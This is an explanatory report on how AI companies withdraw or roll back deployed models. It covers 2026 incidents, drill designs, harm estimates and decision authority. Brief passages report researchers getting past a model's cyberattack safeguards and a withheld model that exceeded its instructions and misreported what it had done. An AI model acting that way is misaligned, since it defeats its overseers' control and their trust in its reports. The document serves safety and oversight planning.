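The user trial was a poor check for this fault, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even if nobody can measure them precisely. It hasn't explained who ordered the rollback or what evidence led to the decision on Sunday. Those details would help other companies, which may also have to decide whether to act on the concerns of a few staff when the metrics look good.

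### Withdrawals in 2026

The best-documented withdrawal of 2026 followed a government order. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On the evening of June 11, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The next day went as follows:

| Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
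|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives |
| About 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| About 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable |

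The first and last times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the second comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The other two come from IsDown's copies of the notices, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Those two times are correct only if the site used UTC.

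Anthropic needed about 4 hours 40 minutes from the written order, or nine hours from the phone call. Anthropic and officials spent some of the time before the order arguing. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A drill should record how long the decision and the technical work each take, because faster technical work wouldn't have shortened the argument.

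The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company should find out in advance which groups of users it can cut off separately. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a stricter classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). Customers who used Fable through other companies' clouds waited longer.

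A rollback also requires knowing what to reverse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to Anthropic's programming tool that affected different users at different times, so their complaints didn't match. One change limited the length of some responses, and Anthropic reversed it after four days, according to LeadDev. The underlying model had not changed, so replacing it would not have fixed the problems.

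### Why a model is harder to roll back than ordinary software

Restoring the previous version of an ordinary program may take a few minutes, but an older model also needs its own safeguards. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, and flags possible cybersecurity risks. A probe built for one model won't normally work on another. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, which is too long to wait in an emergency. A company should therefore store each old version with safeguards it has tested on that version.

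Computing capacity is another constraint. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Anthropic planned at launch to remove Fable 5 from subscription plans after two weeks until it had enough capacity. A company this short of computers can't leave a second set idle for an old model. If a fifth of its servers already run the old version, it can immediately move roughly a fifth of the traffic to them. It then has to reload the other servers in batches, which would take 96 minutes for eight batches of 12 minutes each.

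The old version may also no longer be available. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI would retire that model as it introduced GPT-6.2. A retirement date should depend partly on how long the replacement has run without a serious fault.

Many business customers write software that calls one particular version of a model. If the AI company withdraws that version, their software either stops or gets answers from a model they haven't tested. A ServeTheHome writer's development project stopped in June because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained of broken workflows, and the company began to reverse the change within about a day, according to Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints*.

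The company's own agents may depend on the model too. If thousands of them suddenly switch to an older version, some may misread their half-finished work. But leaving them on the faulty model could be worse, particularly if that model ignores instructions.

Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, as Marketing AI Institute pointed out about the GPT-4o case. Z.ai's claim that it can roll back a model worldwide can therefore only apply to copies it runs itself, not to the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in July. For a downloadable model, a drill should measure how quickly the company can warn users and publish a corrected version.

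### Stage one: preparing the rollback

Suppose a company replaces version A of its main model with version B on a Wednesday. At 8 p.m. on Sunday, the on-call engineer, who doesn't know that this is a drill, receives an order through the normal emergency system. The order cites reports that B sometimes gives wrong drug doses. The engineer is to prepare to return everyone to A but wait for final approval before moving any traffic.

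The on-call engineer can bring in specialists in safety, computing capacity and customer support. The control team includes the executive who signed the order, an engineer who can stop the drill, and someone to intercept messages to customers and cloud providers. A second on-call engineer covers real alerts.

Before the order goes out, the control team locks the command that moves customer traffic. A written instruction to wait isn't enough protection, because a tired engineer could misread it, much as the officer in Hawaii misheard the drill message. The times below are suggestions, counted from the order:

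| Check | Pass standard |
|---|---|
| Is the order genuine? | The engineer confirms it within 10 minutes, using a phone number from the emergency plan |
| Can anything reduce the harm sooner? | Within 20 minutes, someone proposes a temporary measure, such as blocking questions about doses |
| Is version A safe? | Within 30 minutes, responders have tested it for the same fault and checked its record for others |
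| Do A's safeguards work? | Within 60 minutes, A matches its earlier results on 1,000 stored test requests, including ones it should refuse |
| Is there enough capacity? | Within 60 minutes, responders have a plan for reloading the servers that covers the daily peak with 20% to spare |
| Who depends on version B? | Within 60 minutes, responders have listed the cloud platforms, customers and internal agents that use it, with someone responsible for each |
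| Can the company switch back? | Within 70 minutes, a second engineer has checked the steps for returning to B |
| Is everyone ready? | Within 75 minutes, responders have reached the person who gives final approval |

The control team then stops the drill and tells everyone that it was a drill. In some drills, a controller should report after half an hour that A has the same fault. Responders pass if they look for an earlier safe version or restrict B, and fail if they continue rolling back to A because the order named it.

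### Stage two: moving 1% of the traffic

The company should hold the second stage within a day, while A is still loaded, and only if A and its safeguards passed the first stage. This time the company should tell everyone involved that it is a drill, because a mistake could affect real users.

The engineers send 1% of new conversations to A for half an hour and then return to B. They choose ordinary chat users whose terms allow a change of version, and exclude customers whose software specifies B and anyone who uses the model for medical or emergency work. Conversations already under way stay on B.

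The engineer in charge aborts the test and returns the traffic to B if:

- requests to A fail at twice the normal rate over ten minutes;
- responses take 50% longer than usual;
- any request reaches A without passing through its safeguards;
- the engineers lose the ability to switch back;
- a real emergency begins anywhere in the company.

Anyone watching can also stop the drill. To pass, the engineers should move the chosen traffic to A within ten minutes of the start and back to B within five minutes of the order to return. No conversation should change models halfway through.

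If the company handles 10 million requests an hour, A will receive about 50,000 in the half hour. If one request in 1,000 normally fails, the engineers should expect about 50 failures, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 70. But reviewers could easily miss a harmful fault that affects 0.01% of responses, because it would appear only about five times. The test therefore shows whether the switch works but gives little evidence about whether A is safe.

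It also can't show whether A could handle all the company's traffic, since 1% will probably fit into spare capacity. The company can test this separately by sending A artificial requests at the rate expected at the daily peak. After several successful drills, the company could move a whole region, as Meta did with its storms.

### What a faster rollback saves

The number of harmful responses during a rollback is:

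Harmful responses = requests per hour × share affected × hours

If a model handles 10 million requests an hour and 0.01% of them get harmful responses, it gives 1,000 harmful responses an hour. If all traffic stays on the faulty version until the rollback ends, a 12-hour rollback results in 12,000 harmful responses and a 2-hour one in 2,000. If the company instead spends the first 75 minutes of the 2-hour rollback preparing and then moves traffic steadily to the earlier version over the next 45, the total is about 1,625 (1,250 + 375).

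Slow detection can do far more harm than slow rollback. If the company needs three days to notice the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, users will already have received 72,000 harmful responses. Cutting the rollback from 12 hours to 2 then reduces the total by 12%, from 84,000 to 74,000. The company would do better to look for the fault sooner, for example by having someone read a sample of complaints every few hours after a release.

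A company that rolls back too readily will also do harm. The threshold for stopping AI agents, S ÷ (S + H), applies here too. Suppose a needless rollback costs $2 million (S), and waiting ten hours for better evidence would allow another 10,000 harmful responses, whose total harm is H. If each response does $1,000 of harm on average, as wrong drug doses might, H is $10 million and the company should roll back once the probability that a rollback is needed reaches 17%. If each does $100 of harm, as excessive flattery might, H is $1 million and the threshold rises to 67%.

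The old model may also be worse in other ways. If the old model, A, gives 100 more harmful responses an hour than the new model, B, a needless week-long rollback adds 16,800 harmful responses. That is more than would have occurred during a slow rollback that took 12 hours to complete. Whoever orders a rollback should therefore have to justify keeping it in place after 24 hours.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a withdrawal was a mistake. More than a hundred executives protested that it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension took little away from attackers. Anthropic stood to benefit from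 that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the tests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. But the officials had to decide before Anthropic published those tests.

### Who may order a rollback

The order for Fable 5 arrived three days after Anthropic released the model. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public earlier that month, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Amodei may have resisted only because he thought the evidence was weak. But any chief executive in that position would have strong financial reasons to find the evidence weak, so the decision should not depend on the chief executive alone.

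OpenAI has shown that a company can accept a commercial setback. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a new model, and the news came a day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that tests had found the model could exceed its instructions and misreport what it had done. This is encouraging, but no customer had built anything on that model yet, and withdrawing one that customers already pay for is harder.

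The on-call engineer should be able to order preparations and temporary restrictions without asking anyone, since both are easy to undo. The rollback should need two people: a safety manager who doesn't report to the head of the product, and an engineer who confirms the old version is ready. The head of the product should be able to give them information but not stop them. The chief executive could reverse the rollback afterwards, but only in writing and with reasons the board will see. This arrangement will probably cause some needless rollbacks, which is why the 24-hour review matters.

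A drill can test part of this. An hour into stage one, a controller playing the head of sales could phone the responders, tell them the company's largest customer is about to renew its contract, and ask them to wait until morning. They pass if they record the request and carry on. In another drill, the control team could use Google's method and make the safety manager unreachable, to see whether the deputy knows the decision is now theirs.

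But stage one stops before the rollback can reduce revenue or anger real customers, and the safety manager who approves it may suspect that the head of sales is acting. Holding the drill during a launch week would increase the pressure, but still wouldn't show whether the chief executive would leave a profitable model switched off. A board would learn more from records of real incidents, including how long managers took to approve a rollback after an engineer asked for one, and whether anyone who ordered one by mistake was later passed over for promotion.
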